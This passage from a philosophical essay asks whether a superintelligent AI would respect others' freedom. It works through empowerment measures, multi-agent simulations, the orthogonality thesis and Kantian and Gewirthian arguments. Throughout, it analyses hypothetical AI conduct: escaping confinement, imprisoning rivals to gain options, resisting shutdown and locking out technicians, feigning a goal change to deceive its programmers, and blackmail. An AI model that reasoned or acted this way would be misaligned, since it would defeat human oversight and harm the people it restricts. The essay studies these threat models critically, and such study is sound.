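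Ball came to share their scepticism about a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up. According to the video, its software could reproduce complex human behaviours and earn money trading stocks without anyone telling it to. Ball asks whether it had really made money or only done all right in a simple market simulation.

A gap also remains between the theory and established physics. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in *Empowerment* that some physicists have tried to derive a general tendency to maximise entropy production from first principles, but have so far failed. Salge and colleagues think that if such an attempt succeeded, Wissner-Gross and Freer's work could show how a simple drive to keep options open might arise from physics alone.

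Engineers could still program a machine to keep its options open, whether or not any law of physics favors that behavior. The objections count against the idea that all intelligence must take this form, but they don't settle how such a machine would treat others.

### Control of all possible futures

Wissner-Gross gave a less reassuring account of the theory before he wrote the essay. In a 2013 Gizmodo interview, *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, he suggests that intelligence may emerge from the effort to take control of the world, and specifically of "all possible futures". This would reverse the usual story, in which engineers build a very intelligent machine and it then decides to take over the world.

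He also predicts that such machines would resist confinement. In an early version of the balancing experiment, an agent on a pogo stick found that pushing up and down in a certain pattern would break the simulation. He likens this to an AI trying to escape its box to have more freedom of action later. People who wanted to switch such a machine off or keep it on a single computer would be obstacles to many of its possible futures.

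The interviewer asked how friendly a superintelligence of this kind would be, and Wissner-Gross said there was no universal answer yet. He observed that trading programs compete with each other for scarce resources and seem to have become somewhat indifferent to the human economy. But he denied that such competition is inevitable. If cooperation opens more futures than competition, he expects it to emerge by itself, as it did in the puzzle with the string.

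This position is reasonable, and much more cautious than the essay's prediction of great empathy. It also makes the answer depend entirely on when cooperation opens more futures. We can work that out for particular cases with a simpler measure.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine the later state of its surroundings. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no wine to open, because it is better to be prepared. Salge and colleagues use this example to explain empowerment, and they think the same preference helps explain why people would rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned.

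The definition treats the world as something like a telephone line. The agent sends a message by acting, and receives it by looking at what happens afterwards. The capacity of a line is the largest amount of information it can reliably carry, and empowerment is the capacity of the line from the agent's actions, A, to what its sensors later show, S:

E = the maximum of H(S) − H(S|A), over all ways of choosing A.

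H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the sensors will show. H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what the agent did.

Subtracting the second term deals with the problem of the scrambled buses. Imagine an agent with a two-way switch and two lamps. If the switch controls which lamp lights, H(S) can be 1 bit and H(S|A) is 0, so the agent's empowerment is 1 bit. If one of the lamps lights at random whatever the agent does, both terms are 1 bit and its empowerment is 0. Counting possible futures would give two in both cases.

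In a deterministic world, where every action has one certain outcome, H(S|A) is always 0. The agent does best by spreading its choices evenly over the outcomes, and the formula reduces to

E = log2(number of distinguishable states the agent can reach).

Salge and colleagues calculate empowerment in a maze where an agent can step north, east, south or west, or stay where it is. On an open floor, an agent with two moves has 25 possible sequences of actions but can reach only 13 squares, so its empowerment is 3.70 bits. In a corner it can reach 6 squares, which gives it 2.58 bits. If walls surround it on every side, it can only stay where it is and has 0 bits. They treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so an agent that maximises its empowerment has a reason to stay alive.

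Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does so. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, where only one agent has a key. That agent has more empowerment even if it never leaves. By the same reasoning, an agent with the keys to both rooms could have more empowerment than an agent with only its own key, and might lose some by giving the second key away.

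Empowerment is a better measure of a being's option freedom than path entropy. But an agent that maximises only its own empowerment may have less reason to leave others free. Suppose another being, B, can change the switch after the agent has set it, and does so half the time for reasons of its own. The agent can no longer control which lamp will light, so its empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0. B's unpredictable behaviour could increase path entropy, but for empowerment it is noise, and the agent could recover the whole bit by locking B out of the room. The agent could also recover the bit if B announced each change in advance, so it would benefit from neighbours who do what they have said they will do, or what they are told.

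### Two agents and a door

An invented example illustrates Wissner-Gross's condition for cooperation. Agent A can move among 8 cells of a building. Agent B holds 4 more cells and keeps A out of them. Another 16 cells lie behind a heavy door that takes two agents to open. A is stronger than B and could overpower it, shut it in a cupboard and use its cells. The cupboard doesn't count as a cell, and A's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells it can reach.

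| Situation | Cells A can reach | A's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| B free, but refuses to help | 8 | 3.00 bits |
| B free and helping with the door | 8 + 16 = 24 | 4.58 bits |
| B shut in, door closed | 8 + 4 = 12 | 3.58 bits |
| B free, a machine works the door | 8 + 16 = 24 | 4.58 bits |
| B shut in, a machine works the door | 8 + 4 + 16 = 28 | 4.81 bits |

Even before anyone installs a machine, B's freedom depends on its usefulness to A. If B is willing to help, imprisoning it would halve the number of cells A can reach, a loss of one bit. An agent that cared only about its own options would therefore leave B free, as Wissner-Gross says. If B refused to help, though, A would gain 0.58 bits by imprisoning it.

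Once a machine operates the door, A gains 0.22 bits by shutting B in. A is no less intelligent than before and bears B no ill will; only the door's operation has changed. Since B cannot retaliate either, this case tests whether A respects B's freedom, and A does not.

A might not even need the machine. Opening the door takes B's strength, and if A could chain B beside the door and force it to push, A would reach 28 cells straight away. In the original version, B is protected because it can withhold its help and A can't compel it.

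Like the computing score, the objective does not count what others lose. While B is free and the door is open, B can reach its own 4 cells and the 16 behind the door, which gives it 4.32 bits. In the cupboard B has 0 bits, and A would take all 4.32 from B to gain 0.22 for itself.

Wissner-Gross's point that destruction is hard to undo also gives A a reason not to kill B, since the motor might break and a living B could then help with the door again. But A has the same reason to keep B in the cupboard, because it can easily reverse the imprisonment by letting B out when necessary. An agent that wants to keep its options open may therefore spare other beings' lives while taking away their freedom.

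A defender of the claim can fairly object that the example's numbers favor its conclusion. If B had no cells worth taking, or sometimes found new doors that A would have missed, A would do better to leave B free even with a machine. People might be useful to an AI in ways like these for a long time. But their freedom would then depend on a calculation about the AI's options, and each new invention could change the result.

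### Reducing other agents' options

In the door example, A restricts B in order to get its cells. Agents that compete can also gain from restricting each other directly. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a program he wrote in 1980 to play Othello, a board game in which players take turns to place discs. The program judged positions by adding up several features, and learned from experience how much weight to give each one. It improved greatly when Hibbard added a new feature:

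moves available to the program − moves available to its opponent.

The program learned to keep its own choices open and close off its opponent's. People who played against it often had only one or two legal moves, and nobody in Hibbard's department could beat it any more.

Hibbard concludes that an agent pursuing a goal will tend to increase its own future options and reduce those of agents that compete with it. But the Othello program's aim was to win, and in Othello one player's gain is the other's loss. An agent that only wanted options for itself would not seek to take them from others as an end in itself. Hibbard also accepts that an agent will sometimes calculate that cooperation serves it best.

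Much of life is still competitive in this way. Salge and colleagues mention social status among chimpanzees as one thing that empowerment can describe, and a chimpanzee can usually rise in rank only if another one falls. An AI could also limit people's choices without physical barriers. Hibbard imagines an AI that talks to everyone and knows how they influence one another. It could fail to mention choices it did not want people to make, or use their friends to put pressure on them. People might keep all their previous options but never consider some of them.

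### Groups of option-seekers

The door example has only two agents, and a large group might behave differently. Mann and Garnett (2014), in *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, use causal path entropy to predict what groups do. In their simplest case, eight agents choose between two doors. One door leads to four final options and the other to one, but the agents don't know which is which. Mann and Garnett treat every final option as equally likely for each agent and average over the two possible arrangements of the doors.

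The agents stick together more often than they would by chance. Each agent has a 4 in 5 chance of choosing the first door when it is the good one and a 1 in 5 chance when it is the bad one, so there is about a 17% chance that all eight choose the same door. If each tossed a coin, the chance would be under 1%. In a larger version of the model, sticking together also helps the group avoid danger, because when one agent notices a threat and turns away, the others tend to follow.

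This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that option-seeking leads to social behaviour. But Mann and Garnett acknowledge that their framework offers no clear way to model groups whose members have conflicting preferences. Respecting others' freedom becomes difficult when they want something one doesn't want them to have, and a model without such conflicts can't show what happens in those cases.

The simulations in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) come closer. Every agent tries to maximise its own empowerment and treats the others' actions as interference, like B's changes to the switch. In the simplest simulation, two pendulums hang side by side with an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent can twist only its own pendulum's hinge, and its empowerment reflects how well it can control that pendulum's angle. Upright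 is the favourable position, as it was for the pole on the cart.

The outcome depended on the agents' relative strength. When one could twist much harder than the other, it tended to swing upright and stay there, holding the weaker one back through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright with high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent had.

These results support Wissner-Gross's remark that cooperation depends on the details, and they suggest that relative strength is one of those details. That is worrying if the agent is a machine far more powerful than people. The evidence is limited because pendulums don't reason. Each pendulum's action was chosen by looking only 1.3 seconds ahead, as if the other pendulum were doing nothing. An agent that could anticipate another's help might find more chances to cooperate, and perhaps also more ways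 to dominate.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to copy their neighbours' direction. Without any drive for empowerment, the flock soon moved as one, and the agents lost much of their individual control. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, they instead formed two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In this case, agents that pursued only their own options all kept more of them. However, the agents were equals, and none of them could confine another.

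A small change in what the agents measure can reverse the pattern. Shah and colleagues compare their flock with an earlier simulation by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents tried to maximise the number of different views they might see. Those agents stayed together and lined up. Both objectives reward keeping futures open, but how a group behaves can depend on which sensors the designer chooses.

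Shah and colleagues also had some agents maximise another agent's empowerment instead of their own. When the right-hand pendulum maximised the left-hand one's empowerment, the left-hand one reached the upright position over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could never have done so alone. Wissner-Gross's proposal for machines that maximise humanity's freedom of action would make a similar change on a much larger scale. In a flock of 100, the researchers chose one leader and had all the others maximise its empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose and it moved against the flock, while the other 99 lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction.

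## Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

The simulated pendulums kept whatever goal the researchers gave them because they could not think about it. A superintelligent machine could think about its goal, but the orthogonality thesis implies that we cannot count on it to change that goal as a result. This is a problem for a defender of the claim who hopes the machine would notice that hoarding options or computing power is petty and give it up.

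### What the thesis claims

Bostrom compares intelligence and final goals to the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other. His thesis is that almost any combination of the two is possible in principle, with a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

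Bostrom uses the word "intelligence" rather than "rationality" because some philosophers take rationality to require more than skill at planning. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would prefer agony next Tuesday to a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but he points out that the man could still be an excellent planner, who might, for instance, be very good at arranging to have all his dental work done on Tuesdays.

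Bostrom argues similarly about morality that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might be excellent at planning and still lack what it needs to understand them, though Kantians would dispute this.

He adds in a note that the thesis is about what is logically possible. It does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent machine a particular goal, such as respect for humans. Elsewhere he says that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That may be true, but it is a separate claim about engineering that the thesis does not support.

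### Possible, easy and likely

People who cite the thesis may mean that highly intelligent agents with ruthless goals are possible, that they would be no harder to build than considerate ones, or that they are as likely to arise as considerate ones. These claims are easy to confuse. For example, a bridge that collapses under its first lorry is possible and probably easier to build than a sound one, but such bridges are rare because the people who pay for bridges want to use them.

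A single possible counterexample would refute the claim that a superintelligent machine must respect the freedom of others. Wissner-Gross comes close to making that claim when he calls destructive behaviour highly unintelligent. A weaker claim is that such machines would respect others' freedom by default, meaning that they usually would unless somebody worked hard to prevent it. The mere possibility of a ruthless machine doesn't refute this weaker claim. To judge it, we would need to know which goals builders are likely to choose, how reliably training produces them, and whether the machines would keep them.

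If ruthless machines were much harder to build than considerate ones, a careless company would usually end up with a considerate machine, and a would-be tyrant might fail to get the ruthless one he wanted. If both kinds were equally hard to build, the result would depend a great deal on who the builders were and what they intended.

Engineers don't pick an AI's goals at random, and nobody has shown that all goals are equally likely. So even if considerate goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, it doesn't follow that a superintelligent machine would almost certainly have some other kind.

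### Armstrong's arguments

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, gives the most detailed defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, so he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what they were. He then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any remaining goal. He doesn't need to make the same argument for less intelligent agents, because it is always possible to make an agent less intelligent.

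Armstrong's first argument uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that can have any measurable goal because it pursues whatever earns it reward. He imagines asking it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal G. If the design would work, a machine with goal G is possible, even though AIXI itself could never be run.

Anyone who denies the thesis for G must therefore say that even this designer would fail, and that a human society with a million years and every incentive to succeed would also fail to design such a machine. They must also say that a rich and determined society could not achieve G by its own efforts, because Armstrong counts a society working towards G as an intelligent system with that goal.

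This last consequence is very hard to accept for the goals that matter here. Suppose G is the goal of keeping another people captive. Human societies have pursued that goal for centuries, with the help of capable lawyers, engineers and bookkeepers.

A critic could reply that most slaveholders wanted captives for their labour, so captivity was only an instrumental goal. Armstrong answers this kind of objection by noting that a man with a gun to his head may put all his ability into doing what the gunman wants, and a clerk may do much the same for a salary. An engineer could combine the employer and the clerk in a single program, which would pursue the employer's goal with all the clerk's ability. The employer part wouldn't need to be clever, because it would only have to measure progress and give rewards or punishments.

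Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable when applied to superhuman machines. People would have to create them through some process, such as an AI improving itself, and that process might always lead to the same few goals. He calls this idea convergence.

He replies that an AI with goal G has a reason to give G to any more intelligent AI it builds, because a successor with a different goal would make G less likely to be achieved. A believer in convergence has to accept that a superintelligence with goal G could exist and that an AI with goal G could build a superintelligence, but insist that the AI would always fail to build one that shared its goal, even if it knew about the problem and did everything it could to prevent it. The believer also has to claim that an AI that made itself more intelligent would always lose its goal.

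Armstrong also asks why failure should lead to convergence at all. An AI that made a mistake in passing on its goal might produce a successor with any of a wide range of goals.

Another argument involves an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose a town is considering three policies, and the Oracle forecasts that they would leave 200, 5,000 or 20,000 people free to move away. A less intelligent AI could use these forecasts to choose the third policy if its goal were for people to be free, or the first if its goal were to keep them captive. In either case, the AI and the Oracle together would in effect be a superintelligence with the AI's goal. Anyone who denies this would have to say that nobody could build an Oracle, even though any superintelligence needs to forecast the results of its own actions.

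These arguments make a strong case that a highly intelligent machine could have a ruthless goal, which is enough to defeat the claim that it must respect others. They don't show that such a machine would be easy to build. Armstrong says he hasn't proved the thesis for agents that humans could build, and he admits his reply to convergence works less well against the weaker idea that some goals are out of reach. An AI may also try and fail to pass on its goal, as the researchers in the coin experiment did.

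We can learn even less from the arguments about what is likely. Most superintelligent machines might turn out considerate simply because most of their builders wanted that. Armstrong concludes only that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, so designers will have to work on the goals directly.

### Whether a general intelligence would question its goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to how people use the orthogonality thesis. The usual argument that AI threatens human survival combines this thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Müller and Cannon think both premises can be true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

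They argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, meaning the kind humans have, but more of it. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a goal without questioning the goal.

They illustrate the difference with game-playing programs. Some already play far better than any human but are harmless because they have no information about the world outside the game. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to look beyond the board and realise that its power supply and its opponent's state of mind also affect its results. But people who look beyond a game sometimes see that something else matters more. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because the point is for both to enjoy it.

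Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program and list thoughts it is supposed to be able to reach, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off. They also list thoughts it is supposed not to reach, such as that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think the line between the two lists is arbitrary.

Someone who expects intelligence to bring respect could go further and say that any machine able to take away our freedom could also ask whether it should. Müller and Cannon don't claim that it would decide in our favour. They think there are some ethical arguments for human extinction, though they don't advocate it, and they accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

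The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent machine could think about its final goal, and expects that it sometimes would, but he asks what standard it would use to judge that goal. Suppose a machine that wants only to make paperclips wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It still has its original goal, so it asks which choice would lead to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be to keep that goal.

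He also says the idea that some thoughts are out of the machine's reach is ambiguous, because it could mean that the machine can't consider them or that it can't conclude they are true. A superintelligent machine can consider anything we can, including the idea that the moon is green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to believe that idea. Müller and Cannon's list includes the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means the number of Go games won, the Go program will correctly conclude that the thought is false. If it means the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, the program can agree that the thought is true without caring about it.

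The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-making machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips would never have been its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do.

He later admits that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a stable final goal of that kind. The assumption would be false if there were an objective morality that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, which he doubts but does not rule out.

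Häggström's reply is convincing for a machine with a single, clearly defined final goal, but less so for one that resembles us. He thinks people change their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want, and a trained network might be confused in the same way. A system with several half-formed goals can use one to judge another, so thinking could change its goals a great deal.

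But there's no particular reason the change should be towards respect. A prison guard who thinks hard about his work might resign, or he might decide that his sympathy for the prisoners was the mistake. The result depends on which of his attitudes he uses to judge the others.

Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to comments from Armstrong. A machine's goal might change as the machine reflects, until it settles on a final goal. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could settle on almost any goal. If there is one objective morality that intelligent agents must obey, it could settle on only one. In the middle position, it could settle on any of a moderate number of goals, so designers would need to find the good ones and make sure the machine started close enough to reach one of them.

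### A machine that rewrites its own goal

Häggström had already helped to describe a machine that does have a reason to change its final goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) begins with a story about an AI that cares only about paperclips. When it reaches human-level intelligence, it realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe from being turned off.

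The AI rewrites its utility function, the formula it uses to rank outcomes, to give its programmers' desires as much weight as paperclips. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off. Later it gives a third of the weight to human flourishing so people outside the project won't fear it, and makes its code easier to read so they can check it.

Miller and colleagues explain the reasoning with a game in which an AI promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. To use invented numbers, suppose the AI gains 10 points if Alice is nice and loses 3 by rewarding her. Once she has been nice, the AI gets 10 points by breaking its promise and only 7 by keeping it. Alice can foresee this, so she isn't nice, and the AI gets nothing.

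Now suppose the AI first changes its utility function so that it loses 5 points for breaking a promise. It would then get 5 points for breaking its promise and 7 for keeping it. If Alice can see the change, she has a reason to be nice, and the AI gets 7 points instead of 0, which is better even by the standard of its old goal.

This works only if others can see at least part of the AI's utility function and the AI cares how they treat it. Miller and colleagues therefore think the result depends on the AI's surroundings. If it is by far the most powerful agent around, the orthogonality thesis applies in full. If it has a few powerful neighbours, it will probably make some changes to its utility function. If many similar AIs are competing to survive, each may give up almost all of its original goal, and they may all end up with nearly the same one. Miller and colleagues challenge the idea that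 any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment, but they leave open that each combination is possible in some environment.

The story offers some hope to people who expect intelligence to bring respect. The AI becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips but doesn't, because it no longer wants to. It holds back even though nobody could punish it and it ends up with fewer paperclips. It would come close to passing the test of respect, although an AI that cares about human flourishing might still make people's choices for them.

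However, the AI changed its goal because people had the power to turn it off. Miller and colleagues point out that it would have done even better by convincing them it had changed when it hadn't. The same reasoning could also lead an AI to adopt worse goals. For example, it might make itself want to carry out its threats so that it could blackmail others more effectively.

In another example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. The allies agree because they expect the extra thumbtacks to make up for the lost paperclips. An AI that changes its goal to suit powerful neighbours will respect people only if those neighbours want it to, and people who have no power over it may get no respect from it.

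### Selection for more intelligence

Nick Land, the philosopher who treats the growth of intelligence as an end in itself, rejects the orthogonality thesis for a different reason. He thinks competition turns useful means into ends. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, develops his view. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but questions whether a machine that kept reflecting on and improving itself would remain devoted to paperclips.

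The argument is that devotion to making paperclips would put a machine at a disadvantage. As its understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It must also refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that simply seek more intelligence and more options have neither problem, so over time they should win. The essayist calls the goal that would then prevail "More Intelligence", Land's name for it.

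The essayist draws some evidence from human history. Our ancestors' urges to explore and gain status helped them survive, but combined with general intelligence, those urges led to rockets and abstract mathematics. On this view, a machine's goals should grow in a similar way as it becomes more intelligent.

The obvious objection is that a paperclip maximiser can want intelligence too, as a means of making paperclips. It could spend a thousand years doing research and defeating rivals before making any. The essayist accepts this, but thinks that over the long run selection would still favour machines that want intelligence for its own sake. Their advantage would depend on how much keeping a goal like making paperclips holds a machine back, which the essayist does not measure. The essay lists results that would count against this view, such as self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary goals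 from drift, or machines that want intelligence regularly losing to machines with narrow goals.

A paperclip maximiser might also need to win only once, because competition could no longer remove it if it became powerful enough to suppress every rival. The essayist calls this the crux and replies that keeping so much power would take a great deal of intelligence. That seems right, but the machine could still use its intelligence to make paperclips.

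In the comments, one reader objected that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent. Small AIs that copied themselves quickly and easily might similarly outcompete a few brilliant ones through speed, numbers and variety. A reply pointed out that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. That is a fair point about ants, but AIs could copy themselves and pick up useful tricks from competitors much faster than ants evolve.

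*Artificial Will*, a book chapter from the philosophy publisher Urbanomic, makes a similar case using Nietzsche's idea of the will to power. Any system with a goal needs means such as creativity and resources to achieve it, and the chapter concludes that acquiring these means is the true end of all intelligence. This doesn't follow, because people need to breathe to do almost anything, yet few would say that breathing is what they live for.

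If Land is right, though, the orthogonality thesis would be false in practice, because competition would leave mainly machines with a single goal, more intelligence. A machine could pursue that goal by taking everyone else's resources, just as the machine that scored points for computing power did. Land's conclusion therefore gives these machines no reason to respect anyone's freedom.

The essayist says the argument does not imply that an AI would love humans. When another reader commented that a reflective AI would put itself before us in any conflict, the essayist replied that the essay had not argued that peaceful coexistence was likely. Showing that intelligence favours certain goals therefore does not show that it favours respect for the freedom of others.

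### Values that develop along with knowledge

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) makes a more reassuring evolutionary argument, that knowledge and values developed together in living things because both helped them survive. For example, an animal that tastes something bitter spits it out. The taste is a judgement that the food is bad and also works as a prediction that it may be poisonous. Heylighen concludes that separating intelligence neatly from goals is convenient for mathematics but unrealistic for real minds.

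He thinks any intelligent system needs values to direct its attention. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible games. No computer could examine them all, and there are far more possibilities in the real world than in chess. A machine that judged every possible plan only by how well it served one final goal would never finish. Animals avoid this problem because they have many partly conflicting values that direct their attention to what is likely to matter.

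Heylighen argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They learn to continue human writing, which contains human values as well as facts. If someone asks a language model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it looks for plausible steps. He puts the chance that it would suggest feeding people into the machinery at zero, because that idea is so far from anything in ordinary writing.

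This argument is more relevant to what AIs would do by default than anything Bostrom or Armstrong offers, because it concerns how companies actually build them. If a model learns facts and human values from the same texts, a considerate model may be easier to build than a ruthless one.

The argument about attention is weaker. Chess programs play better than any human without examining 10^88 games, and their only final goal is to win. They learn to focus on positions that tend to lead to victory. Heylighen would say that such shortcuts don't transfer easily to other problems. That is a reasonable point about older programs, but it doesn't show that a more general system couldn't learn shortcuts for a ruthless goal.

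Heylighen may be right that an intelligent agent needs some values in order to think at all, but values that direct attention needn't be kind. A wolf's values work well for the wolf by helping it pick out the lame deer from the herd, but they don't benefit the deer.

A language model's values come from what people have written, and Heylighen expects most of that writing to condemn murder and theft. But people have also written admiringly about conquest and left detailed accounts of how to run an empire. More importantly, an AI built only to be intelligent, with no human values in its training, could not learn to be considerate from people, as a language model might.

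Heylighen and Land disagree about what selection will favour. Land's argument depends on AIs competing for their own survival and growth, while Heylighen thinks that people select AIs for usefulness, which makes them submissive and inclined to flatter. He therefore sees no reason for them to want to dominate anyone. But he accepts that criminals may ask for their help, and that developers must train them to refuse. An AI that readily does what its user wants may help that user control other people, even if it has no wish to control anyone itself.

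## Whether reason alone requires respect for autonomy

Immanuel Kant thought that reason alone requires every rational being to respect others. If he was right, a machine that reasoned well enough could work this out whatever goals its training had given it, and might refuse to help anyone control other people. It would also have a reason to respect others whether or not it gained by doing so.

### From valuing oneself to valuing others

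According to Kant's formula of humanity, we should treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. By humanity he means roughly the capacity to set goals and govern oneself by reasons, so a machine could have it too. Kant allows some uses of other people. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, and the driver agrees because he wants the fare. But a passenger who hides that she has no money treats him merely as a means, because he can't agree to a plan that depends on deceiving him.

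Anyone who followed the formula would come close to respecting autonomy, since deceiving or forcing people stops them from deciding for themselves. It is difficult to show that a rational agent has to follow it. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard made one of the best-known modern attempts in 1996.

Korsgaard starts from the roles that give people reasons to act. A nurse gets up for a night shift because she is a nurse and cares about being a good one. She could give up nursing, but she would then need some other role, because she is the kind of being that needs reasons to act. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who treats anything as worth doing already values their own capacity to act for reasons, which Kant calls humanity.

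So far the nurse has no reason to value anyone else's humanity, and Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone won't supply one. If I value my humanity, I must admit that yours matters to you in the same way, but I can admit this and still ignore you. Korsgaard therefore adds that reasons are public, much like the meanings of words. If you torment a stranger and he asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you can't help hearing a reason to stop rather than mere noise, which means that his humanity already counts for something with you.

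A machine might learn from the man's question only that he was in pain and might fight back. It could understand every word without treating his pain as a reason to stop. Korsgaard could reply that the machine hadn't fully understood him. She may be right, but it could lack this kind of understanding and still predict everything he was going to do.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, cites another objection, from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. It seems possible to imagine a thoroughly coherent Caligula, a tyrant who wants to cause as much suffering as he can and whose beliefs and plans all fit together.

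### Gewirth's argument for a right to freedom

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought that consistency was enough. His argument is especially relevant to the claim about AI because its conclusion is that every agent must accept a right to freedom. He first set it out at length in 1978, and in outline it runs:

1. I act for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least in the sense of being worth achieving.
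3. I can't achieve this or any other purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
4. I have a right to freedom and well-being.
5. The ground of my right is that I am an agent with purposes, so every such agent has the same right.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains that freedom here means controlling one's behaviour through informed and unforced choice. This is closer to autonomy than to having many options. Well-being covers life, health, food and whatever else protects or expands a person's ability to act, such as safe working conditions and education.

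Steps 1 and 2 require no moral assumptions. Even a burglar thinks his burglary is worth carrying out, or he wouldn't do it. Step 3 adds that he needs to be alive and unconfined to do it, or to do anything else he might want.

Step 4 needs more support. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends it by supposing that an agent denies having the right. The agent then can't hold that other people ought to leave its freedom alone. So it must accept that they may take its freedom away, and that it may go without freedom. But it accepted at step 3 that it must have freedom, so it contradicts itself.

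This right is prudential, meaning that the agent claims it because of its own needs. It becomes a moral right only at step 5, where the agent has to extend it to everyone else. A very clever agent might try to avoid this by claiming the right because of its intelligence. Gewirth answers that it would then have to accept that it would have no right if it were stupid, and by step 4 no agent can accept having no right. He also holds that being an agent with purposes is not a matter of degree, so a superintelligent machine would have no greater right to freedom than an ordinary person.

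Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires every agent to respect the rights to freedom and well-being of those its actions affect, as well as its own.

### Where a machine could stop

A machine whose final goal is to score as highly as possible on a very good test of intelligence can probably accept the first two steps of Gewirth's argument. Kornai (2014) argues in *Bounding the impact of AGI* that any artificial general intelligence, a machine with at least human levels of autonomy and rationality, would count as an agent of the kind Gewirth describes.

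Step 3 is a little less secure for software than for people. The machine needs electricity and working hardware, and it needs people not to interfere. But if it could make a copy that would score just as well, it might have no reason to avoid being switched off. Petersen quotes Bostrom's view that for software agents, preserving a goal can matter more than preserving any particular body or copy. Such a machine needs some agent to be free to pursue its goal, but that agent need not be the machine itself.

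The machine can most easily stop at step 4. It can recognise that it needs electricity, and do whatever keeps the supply on, without thinking anybody owes it electricity. Similarly, a goalkeeper must keep the ball out of the net, but she doesn't think the other team's strikers have a duty not to shoot.

The philosopher Martin Golding raised this kind of objection. He doubted that "I must have freedom" contradicts "I may go without freedom", because the "must" seemed to state only a need, while the "may" gives moral permission. Gewirth replies that an agent demands what it needs rather than stating its needs as a detached observer would, and that both "must" and "may" express what the agent's own purposes require.

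The reply restores the contradiction but weakens the conclusion. If "others may not take my freedom" means only that my purposes require others to leave it alone, they do not yet have a duty to do so. Similarly, strikers can agree that a goalkeeper's purposes require them to miss without having any duty to miss.

Golding also pointed out that an amoralist, someone with no use for moral ideas, needn't say anything about rights. The amoralist doesn't have to accept that others may interfere with him, because he doesn't think in terms of what people may and may not do. Gewirth calls this a very acute point and says he had raised it against his own argument.

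By Gewirth's reasoning, an amoralist who wants to survive a fire, and can do so only by running for the exit, must accept that he ought to run. He must then accept that he ought to be free to run, and so that other people ought not to block the door. Because he thinks his own needs are the reason they ought not to block it, he regards this as something they owe him, and Gewirth says that this amounts to claiming a right.

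A machine in a power cut could follow the reasoning as far as "I ought to start the generator", which is advice to itself about how to reach its goal. It can do everything that goal requires without also concluding that the technicians have a duty not to stop it. If they want it switched off, stopping it serves their goals, so a good planner will expect them to try. It might lock the generator room to prevent them.

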